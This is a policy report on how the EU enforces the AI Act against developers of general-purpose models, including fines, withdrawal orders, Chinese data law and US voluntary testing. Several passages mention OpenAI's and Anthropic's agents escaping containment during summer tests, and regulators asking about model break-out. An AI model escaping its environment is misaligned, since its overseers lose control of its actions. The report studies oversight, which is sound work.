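The Commission used Article 91 for the first time in the last week of August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview published on 26 August that it had used its new powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August, the Monday of that week. The later date of 1 September comes from Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which reported a later statement by Virkkunen.

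*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to a Commission spokesman. Virkkunen described two sets of questions, and that figure is for the set on copyright, so the safety effort was smaller than the total would make it look. The Commission sent the copyright questions to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

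The Commission sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models but has not disclosed how many. It asked how they protect their models and buildings to prevent people or an AI system from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, such as evaluating their models and reporting serious incidents.

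Some leading developers did not receive the safety questions because, Virkkunen explained, the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Formal requests therefore partly substitute for close dialogue, and the Commission's guidelines also suggest this. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies that have not signed the code of practice can expect more requests and more detailed questions. Meta has not signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

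The Commission has not published the list of recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. It is unclear whether any recipient was Chinese, since the spokesman's reference to Asia could mean Japanese or South Korean companies. Chinese developers are still likely candidates for the copyright questions, because the open-source exemption does not cover the training-data summary. However, their older models have until 2027 to comply. Fortune reported that the AI Office would monitor DeepSeek as well as OpenAI, but the office can monitor a company without contacting it.

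The Commission has not described the replies to the August requests. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which resembles a term from EU competition law. Under that law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Euractiv describes a similar two-step approach under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company does not reply, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one.

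### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents appear to be separate from the August round. Stanciuc dates them to October and reports that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they affected any EU-based organisation. Virkkunen described the August questions as being about general practices.

The evidence is not conclusive. The Commission has not published either set of questions, and the October date may only reflect when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the requests, on 14 October. The two sets also overlap on how companies contain their models. Both companies could have received general questions in August and specific ones later.

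The office moved from informal contact to formal requests over several weeks. On 31 July, officials told reporters that both companies had briefed the Commission privately before the incidents became public, and that it might follow up "more formally", according to a report on Euronext. The office sent the requests after finding the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

Both companies have replied. In early December a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", so by then it had not formally evaluated either company's models in connection with the incidents. The Commission has not announced an Article 92 evaluation of any other developer. It could order one before opening proceedings, since the implementing act allows it to use its investigative powers first.

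An evaluation might add little in these two cases. The Commission wants to know what happened during tests in the summer and whether the companies had assessed the risks beforehand. Logs and internal emails would show that better than a new test of the model. Evaluations would be more useful where a developer has done little testing of its own, or where officials doubt its results.

### Staff, advisers and contractors

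The AI Office would need enough skilled people to carry out such an evaluation, and the relevant team has 36 to 40 people, according to published figures. Virkkunen said in June that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The Next Web reported in late July that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people. Two days later a Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. Recruitment or different ways of counting could explain these small differences.

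The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for the office. Fortune described them as an expansion already under way, but the official told Soares that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The safety and compliance teams together have 72 staff, and would have only 110 even if they got all the new posts. Compliance staff may also have to work on other parts of the Act, so the real gap is probably wider. Christoph also notes that the amendment to the Act, which was still under negotiation when he wrote in May, would give the office new work supervising AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model.

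The office is trying to fill the gap with outsiders. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation, and it can draw on the 60 panel members, whom the Commission pays for work it requests. It has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and one part of the contract covers evaluating AI agents. ENISA helps with cybersecurity.

This may be enough for a few evaluations a year, especially if contractors design the tests. But contractors cannot do the legal work around a test, such as writing a decision that will survive a court challenge, consulting the Board and handling a company's objections. Christoph adds that the pool of people qualified to assess the most advanced models is even smaller than the office's staff.

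### The dispute over resources and reach

Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups raised the staffing problem in May, before the powers took effect. They wrote to the Commission that the office's resources did not match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that helped organise an open letter to the Commission in July, told Soares that about 35 people worked on enforcement. She said they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

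That advice makes sense for a small team, but it risks overlooking developers that already get little of the EU's attention. Most of the companies with the strongest models already talk to the AI Office. If the office spends its time on them, a Chinese developer slightly behind the frontier, with no representative in Europe and few published safety tests, may get only a copyright questionnaire.

Other critics doubt that the law is adequate. Barry Scannell, the lawyer who disputes the Act's reach over testing, told MLex (2026) in September that the Act was "not enough to regulate frontier AI models" after recent advances, particularly in cybersecurity. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead member on AI, complained after the Hugging Face breach that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The officials who spoke on 31 July said that the companies had told them first. Both statements can be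 true, since a private briefing to the Commission does not reach Parliament. Either way, the EU depended on the company to disclose the breach.

Virkkunen answers that the existing rules can deal with rogue systems, as Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) reported in October. She has also said that the Commission is ready to take every step necessary to make companies comply. The Commission can reasonably argue that it is not moving slowly by its own standards. The Digital Services Act's rules for large online platforms began to apply in August 2023, and Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January would come four or five months after the AI Office gained its powers.

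## What happens when a foreign developer refuses an EU order

The European Commission has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The two companies it may soon bring cases against, OpenAI and Anthropic, both answered its questions, so nobody has seen how it treats a developer that doesn't answer. The Act and the Commission's procedural rules set out what the Commission could do. Older cases, in which foreign companies resisted European regulators under other laws, suggest how much of that would work.

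A developer could lawfully refuse an order if it had never placed the model on the EU market, or if the model was old enough that the developer had until August 2027 to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to work out which of their models are already subject to enforcement and to document the reasons.

### From a missed deadline to a fine

Imagine a laboratory outside the EU that has European users and a model in the systemic-risk class. The AI Office asks for its test results under Article 91, and the deadline passes without a reply. The Commission can now seek a fine without showing that the model is dangerous. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of four things:

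- breaks the Act's rules for model providers
- ignores a request for documents or information, or answers it falsely or incompletely
- fails to take a measure that the Commission requested
- fails to give access to a model for an evaluation

The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 sets the procedure. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in an official EU language and in no more than 50 pages, not counting evidence. It can see the documents behind the findings with business secrets redacted, and its outside lawyers and experts may read the unredacted file if they accept confidentiality terms. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

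Waiting for the time limit to expire is a poor strategy for the developer. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but if the refusal is continuing, that period starts only when the refusal ends. Each formal step, such as another request for information, restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and each attempt to enforce payment restarts that period.

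It is less clear whether the Commission can charge a developer for each day of refusal. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it describes how to set the amount, and the implementing regulation mentions them too. But the sentence in Article 101 that gives the Commission its power to penalize developers covers only fines, and the Article sets no ceiling for a daily charge. A developer could argue that the Commission has no power to charge by the day. If a court agreed, one that ignored its fine would owe no more after a year than on the first day, unless the Commission started a new case.

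### How large the fine can be

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. Below a turnover of €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |
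| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €150 million | 3% |

A fine of €15 million could bankrupt a laboratory with a turnover of €20 million. The maximum is the same for a laboratory with no revenue. The Commission is unlikely to go that far, because it must keep the fine proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also take account of commitments the provider has made, including under the code of practice. But turnover is a poor guide to what an AI company can afford. A laboratory with little revenue may have rich investors, and €15 million is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

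If a laboratory belongs to a larger group, the maximum fine depends on whose turnover counts. Alibaba's turnover is more than €100 billion a year, so the maximum would exceed €3 billion if the Commission used that figure in a case about Qwen. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion. The Commission uses group turnover in competition cases, but Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover, and no court has ruled on whether that includes the rest of the group.

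Christoph also gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold documents or refuse access. The current text of Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four grounds for a fine. If the fine for refusal were lower than the fine for a breach, a company whose tests had gone badly could save money by withholding the results.

### The authorised representative

A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm established in the EU, before it places a general-purpose model on the market, so that the Commission has someone to send its order to. Friedl (2025), a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, notes that the EU uses the same approach in its laws on data protection, online platforms, cybersecurity and medical devices.

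Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the text of the representative's duties. The representative must check that the provider has written its technical documentation and met its other obligations. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, give it to the AI Office on a reasoned request, and cooperate with any action the office takes. The office can address the representative in addition to or instead of the provider.

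The representative's copy of the documentation is the most useful part of this arrangement for a government interested in dangerous capabilities. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, the documentation includes the developer's evaluation results. Because the representative holds the copy inside the EU, the AI Office could obtain those results even if the developer had stopped responding, provided the developer had sent the representative complete documents.

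The representative is much less useful for collecting fines, because Article 101 allows fines on providers and Article 54 does not make the representative liable for the provider's breaches. The representative must also resign if it has reason to believe the provider is violating the Act, and immediately tell the AI Office why. The office would be warned, but it would lose its contact in the EU just as the dispute became serious. Article 54 does not settle whether a representative that has resigned must keep the documents for the rest of the ten years.

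Developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk class do not need a representative. Others may fail to appoint one, which is itself a breach, although data protection cases suggest the fine can be small. In July 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined the American company behind Character.AI, a chatbot service, €158,000 for several breaches, including appointing its EU representative late, according to Radiocor's *AI*, an Italian news agency report.

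South Korea has a similar rule, but it depends on the size of the business. Under the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, a large AI business without a Korean office must name a domestic agent. The size thresholds in the accompanying decree include a worldwide turnover of 1 trillion won (about €600 million) and an average of a million Korean users a day. A large Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by publishing its model's weights, as it might in the EU. A small laboratory with a dangerous model would probably fall outside the Korean rule, but the European one would probably cover it if the model were in the systemic-risk class.

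The Korean law also holds the foreign company responsible for its agent's breaches of duty. But the maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The rule works mainly on companies that want to stay on good terms with the government.

### Collecting a fine from a company with nothing in Europe

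A Commission decision imposing a fine is enforceable in every member state under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, through ordinary national court procedures. Bailiffs can therefore seize a company's assets in the EU to collect the fine. Meta runs its European business from Ireland and has property, staff and bank accounts there, whereas DeepSeek told Italy's competition authority that it has no offices or establishments outside China.

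Even DeepSeek might have something to seize, such as payments that European customers owe it. But a company that gives its models away and sells access cheaply is unlikely to have much. If a developer has an EU subsidiary, the Commission would still have to show that the subsidiary is liable for the parent's fine. EU competition law often treats the two as one business, but nobody has tested whether the AI Act allows this. To collect a fine outside the EU, the Commission would need a foreign court, and courts in the United States and China do not generally collect other governments' fines.

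The best-known example comes from another law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which national authorities enforce. Clearview AI is an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million and issued four orders, with further penalties if it did not comply. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* records that the authority also found Clearview had failed to designate an EU representative. Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision unlawful and unenforceable, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*.

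Clearview did not file an objection, so it lost its right to appeal, the Dutch authority told the law firm Pinsent Masons. The privacy group noyb said in October 2025 that Clearview had no EU establishment and had not paid its European fines (The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025)).

The authorities and campaigners then turned to Clearview's managers. The Dutch authority's chairman said it would investigate whether it could hold them personally liable for directing the violations. Noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which has criminal penalties for some data protection offences. According to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*, noyb argues that executives could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. Article 101 of the AI Act provides for fines on providers of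 general-purpose models, but not on their managers.

Clearview is an extreme case because it sells to police and intelligence agencies and could do without European customers. A developer that wants companies in Germany or France to build on its models has more to lose from an unpaid fine. Those companies' lawyers would notice the fine, and the debt would make it much harder to open a European office. This pressure disappears if the developer doesn't need European revenue.

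### Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

If a fine has no effect, the Commission can try to remove the model from the market. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets it ask a provider, where "necessary and appropriate", to take steps to comply with the ordinary duties in Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks another fine.

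The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a model's risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. A developer could block that evaluation, and therefore the request, by denying officials access to the model. Officials could still evaluate the model if they could test the public version or download the weights.

The text sets no such condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall. Read literally, the Article makes it easier for the Commission to request that an untested model be withdrawn than to request that it be fixed. The Commission would still have to show that withdrawal was proportionate, and a developer would argue that failing to answer a letter does not prove its model is dangerous. The Commission could reply that it cannot measure the risk without the evidence the developer is withholding, and that the developer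 should not benefit from the resulting uncertainty.

In an emergency, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including a ban on making a model available. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, but the Commission needs only an initial finding that the provider broke the Act. A developer might object that the Commission was supposed to write procedural rules under the Act, not give itself a new power to ban models. Because Article 93 already allows restrictions, the objection would mostly concern the speed of the decision and the lower standard of proof.

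Most disputes would probably end earlier. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue before requesting a measure, and a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments during it. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the case, but it can reopen the case if the provider breaks them or gave misleading information.

The Commission has begun to mention the stronger measures in public. Asked about OpenAI's escaped agents on 11 September 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The threat was aimed at companies that were cooperating, as ENISA already had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

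### DeepSeek's dispute with Italy

DeepSeek's dispute with Italy is the closest precedent for a Chinese developer's refusal. It also began under data protection law, so it shows how the company behaves but doesn't establish what the AI Act allows. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

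The Garante rejected this within a day. Its investigators found that the app was no longer in the Apple and Google stores but that the website still worked in Italy, at least for people who already had accounts. In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante concluded that DeepSeek was clearly offering its service to people in Italy, so the regulation applied. It ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing their data. It also found that the company had not appointed an EU representative or properly answered the authority's questions.

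DeepSeek had withdrawn its app before the order, although news reports said Italy had blocked it. The order did not remove the website. Officials from another Italian authority could still question the chatbot and record its answers on 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the order.

That authority was the AGCM, which enforces competition and consumer law. In April 2025 it had opened a case over DeepSeek's failure to warn users clearly that its models can invent facts. This time the company took part. It asked to see the case file in August, offered commitments and attended a hearing in September, and answered the authority's questions on 22 September, more than five months after the case began.

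On 16 December 2025, AGCM (2025) made DeepSeek's commitments binding and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek promised permanent warnings in Italian, a full Italian translation of its terms, and technical work to reduce invented answers, including better filtering of training data. The authority remarked that the translated terms would be the first national version of the site. DeepSeek had 90 days to make the changes and 120 days to report on them, and faced a fine of up to €10 million if it failed to comply. It is unclear whether it met those deadlines, or whether the Garante has finished its own investigation.

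DeepSeek denied that one EU-based law applied to it, then negotiated under another within the same year. The Garante's order would have required it to stop serving Italians or overhaul how it stores their data, while the AGCM accepted warning labels and an effort to improve. The AGCM also offered to end its case without a finding of guilt, which the AI Act's binding commitments could also allow. An order to hand over unpublished test results or an unreleased model would require much more than warning labels, so DeepSeek's cooperation with the AGCM is weak evidence that it would comply with such an order.

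### Apps, websites and downloaded weights

The rules for general-purpose models bind only the provider, according to the European Commission's FAQ. A company that buys model licences for its employees does not have to check whether the model complies with the Act. Article 93 also applies only to providers, so it gives the Commission no direct power over the app stores, cloud companies and websites that deliver a foreign model to Europeans. If the developer won't withdraw the model, the Commission has to either persuade these companies to stop offering it or use other laws.

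Apps are the easiest product to remove, because most people get them from Apple or Google, which both have European subsidiaries. The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) tried to get DeepSeek's apps removed this way. On 6 May 2025 the commissioner asked the company to remove its apps from the German stores, stop illegally transferring personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act.

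This kind of notice obliges the platform to review the content, but not to remove it. By August the app was still available, Google had declined to remove it and Apple had not responded, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this method asks Apple and Google to judge complicated data protection disputes, and that an app might become illegal in one country while remaining acceptable in another.

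The Commission would be in a stronger position than the Berlin authority. It could make one decision for the whole EU, and it supervises both app stores directly under the Digital Services Act, so they have reason to take its notices seriously. It would also have a formal finding that the model broke the AI Act, whereas the stores had to judge Berlin's accusation for themselves. Apple and Google might still challenge the notice in court, but few companies would want to defend another firm's chatbot against their own regulator.

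A closed model that runs on the developer's own servers is harder for regulators to keep out of the EU if the developer refuses to block European visitors. The Italian case shows that a website can stay online after authorities issue an order to its owner. Product-safety law might help. The AI Office now supervises AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and the EU's general regulation on market surveillance lets authorities ask internet companies to restrict access to a website when a serious risk cannot otherwise be removed. No one has tested whether the office could use that power against a chatbot, and users could get around a block with a virtual private network, which disguises their location.

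Business customers are more likely to obey. A bank or manufacturer that connects its software to a foreign model has lawyers and auditors, and a reputation to protect, so it would probably change suppliers after a formal withdrawal, even though the model rules place no duty on it. The same applies to the large American cloud companies that host other developers' models in European data centres. Losing these customers could cost a developer with commercial ambitions in Europe more than the fine.

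None of these measures work on weights that people have already downloaded. The Commission could slow new downloads in Europe by asking Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris, to take down the developer's page. But copies would remain on private computers, on Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and in thousands of modified versions that other people have published. Even a developer that obeyed a recall order could not get them back.

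An order to withdraw an open-weight model could still change what businesses do. Siemens, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models into its software, would have to decide whether to keep selling that software. The order would least affect criminals who wanted the model for an attack, since they would already have a copy or could get one from outside the EU.

### Chinese law on handing over data

A Chinese developer that wanted to comply might need Beijing's permission. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored in mainland China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. Under Article 48, a company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan (about €600,000) if the consequences are serious. The authorities can also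 suspend its business or revoke its licence, and fine the managers responsible.

If the two laws conflict, a developer would almost certainly obey the Chinese one. The Chinese fine is far smaller than the €15 million the Commission could impose, but the Chinese authorities can close the company, and its managers live under their jurisdiction.

How far Article 36 applies to the AI Office depends on what the office asks for. The law does not define a law enforcement body, but a regulator that can demand evidence and impose fines probably qualifies. Internal test reports, training records, source code and unpublished weights are all data, and the company would need approval to send any that are stored on servers in mainland China. API access is less clear, because the Commission's testers would send questions and receive newly generated answers, which may not count as handing over stored data.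 The developer could also run the model in a data centre outside China, and it could still point officials to weights it had already published.

The EU's representative system might avoid part of the problem. A developer that sends its documentation to its EU representative before release is not answering a foreign authority's request, and a copy is then held outside China. The Chinese authorities could see this as a way around Article 36. Separate rules on exporting "important data" might also apply, and companies often cannot be sure what counts as important.

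China has other laws against foreign jurisdiction, but they fit this situation less well. The Ministry of Commerce's 2021 rules on the "unjustified extra-territorial application" of foreign law let it forbid Chinese companies to comply with certain foreign measures, but they are aimed at laws that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries, as American sanctions do. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, allows retaliation against foreign states and organisations that discriminate against Chinese companies. The State Council added detailed regulations to it in March 2025. Beijing could invoke this law if the EU banned a Chinese model, especially if the EU still allowed comparable American models.

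These laws have not stopped every exchange. DeepSeek gave the AGCM a written account of how it trains its models and reduces invented answers, and there is no public sign that Beijing objected. But the account was general, and DeepSeek had a commercial reason to give it. Article 36 also gives a credible excuse to companies that would rather not answer, and the Commission would find it hard to tell whether Beijing had refused permission or the company had never asked. Article 101 does not exempt companies whose own government forbids them to answer, although the Commission might take that into account when setting the fine.

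### Beijing's own right to inspect

The Chinese government has access to Chinese developers that the EU would struggle to get. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion. During an inspection, the company must explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithms work, and give officials the technical help they need. China therefore tests many chatbots before release, under legal authority that the EU doesn't clearly have.

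Chinese tests have mostly served a different purpose from those of UK AISI or CAISI. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and check the answers against a list of risks, many of which concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights. A model can pass by refusing to discuss forbidden political subjects, which shows little about whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Later Chinese policy documents put more emphasis on weapons and loss of control, but they are not binding in the same way.

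The measures also apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a model that a Chinese laboratory published only for users abroad could fall outside them. They do not provide for sharing results with foreign governments. The AI Office could learn what the Chinese government knows about a Chinese model only if the EU and China agreed to exchange test results or the developer published them.

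### Washington's objections

American developers have more to lose in Europe than DeepSeek does, and no American law resembles Article 36. A refusal by an American developer would therefore be easier to punish in court, but punishing it would be politically harder. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Bertuzzi expected any decisive action by the Commission to attract Washington's attention, because the Trump administration has been especially assertive in attacking EU digital rules that affect American companies.

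The administration objects that the EU uses regulation to take money from successful American companies and protect its own. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes on American firms. That December the US Trade Representative's office threatened restrictions on European service companies, and named Mistral and Siemens among those that benefit from the American market. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as "an attack on US commercial interests". He compared this possible response with the administration's reaction in 2026 to a planned fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

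The EU answers the American complaint by pointing out that the AI Act applies the same rules and fines to Mistral as to Meta. The text does, but the companies with the most advanced models and the highest turnover are mostly American, so they would face most of the systemic-risk duties and the largest fines. The Commission could weaken the complaint by also acting against a Chinese or European developer. However, its strongest case against a Chinese developer might end with an unpaid fine, while a case against an American one would lead to a paid fine and a trade dispute.

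The US government can also pressure the developers themselves, as it did in September 2026 when it interrupted UK AISI's access to new models. If it asked American developers to withhold new models from the AI Office too, they would have to choose between an EU fine and a conflict with their own government.

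## Testing by agreement in the United States and the United Kingdom

CAISI and UK AISI rely on agreements under which a developer lets government staff test its models, usually before release. No law stops the developer from withdrawing. CAISI, which cannot compel developers to take part, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The EU's AI Office can order a developer to let it evaluate a model, but it had not announced any such order by early December 2026.

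### CAISI's agreements with developers

The American agreements began in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release, and to work with it on measuring and reducing the risks. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published the results.

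The Trump administration kept this arrangement but refocused it on national security. NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. It didn't name the earlier partners, but they were most likely OpenAI and Anthropic.

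The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after their public release and do other research with the companies. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

CAISI can also test models in classified environments, which matters most for tests of weapons knowledge. To check a model's advice about a nuclear device, testers have to compare its answers with classified information. Typing their questions into a company's ordinary service would reveal some of what they know, so they need the model on a secure system.

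The 40 evaluations included models that developers had still not released in May, but NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release or how many different models they covered. If CAISI counted the cyber and biology tests of one model separately, it might have evaluated far fewer than 40 models.

### What developers can keep back

NIST announced the agreements but did not publish their terms with the announcement. It is unclear how long before release a developer must supply a model, whether the agreements cover every new model or only those the developer selects, and whether CAISI may publish its results or warn other governments. It is also unclear what happens if the testers find something dangerous, though NIST's mention of "voluntary product improvements" suggests that the developer decides what to do.

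Unless the agreements contain binding promises, a developer can withhold whatever it likes. It might offer its main chatbot for testing but keep back a model that only its own engineers use. It might give testers API access but no weights, training details or internal test results. NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that sometimes they don't.

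The developer also decides when testers get access to the model. Testers can run a fixed set of questions in a few days, but a difficult cybersecurity test takes longer because an agent may work for many hours and the testers adjust its tools between attempts. A company that hands over a model just before launch can still truthfully say that the government tested it, even if there was no time for the longer tests.

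### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", set up another way for developers to submit models voluntarily. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

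The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads the work, and its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models" after consulting the White House and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together. These partners would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important systems before attackers could get the model. A developer that planned to give the model to trusted partners on 1 October could give officials access from 1 September, and the public might not get it until some time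 after October.

All of this is optional. Section 3(c) of the order, quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray, rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, see some continuity with the Biden White House, which in 2023 obtained voluntary promises from leading developers to test their systems before release. The Trump administration has concentrated on cybersecurity and national security.

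The benchmark measures hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not become a covered frontier model through it. CAISI could still test that model if it had its own agreement with the developer.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test and inflate the scores. But it also means a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and outsiders can't comment on the criteria as they normally can when a federal agency sets a standard. According to Morrison Foerster, officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate.

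The order also complicated CAISI's position. In May, NIST had described the centre as industry's primary government contact for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, the president's order gave the main decision about the most capable models to the head of an intelligence agency.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The White House presented its draft of the voluntary framework on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Two days later, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the framework.

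The details come from people who spoke to journalists. They said the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term had a clear definition. A developer can submit such a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several parts of the administration review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company limits its own employees' use of it.

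The limit on employees is unusual because companies often use a new model internally for some time before they sell it, and most proposals for regulating AI have ignored that period. But the limit would start only when the developer submitted the model, so the developer could use it freely until then.

Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testing a nearly finished model shows them more about the product people will use, but it leaves the developer less time to retrain the model if the results are bad. UK AISI, by contrast, has sometimes tested models whose filters the developer had switched off.

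Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Some companies that publish weights don't know whether they could voluntarily submit a model before release. Review before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall them afterwards.

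The exclusion spares smaller companies that publish their weights the cost and delay of a review, which may help them catch up. But some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models the government has approved. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to worry more about an oligopoly of closed AI companies than about Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exclusion could give Chinese open-source companies a boost that the administration probably didn't want.

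Joseph Hoefer, who leads AI work at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, argued that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. He described it as a way for developers to cooperate before release, and said whether Americans may use Chinese models was a separate fight. That is a fair defence of the framework's design, but Washington still has no agreed way to examine the next Kimi model before its release.

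The secrecy drew criticism from people who want different policies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only technology companies know them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objects to heavy regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Thierer's claim is hard to test, because a company would have to refuse a review and see what the administration did next.

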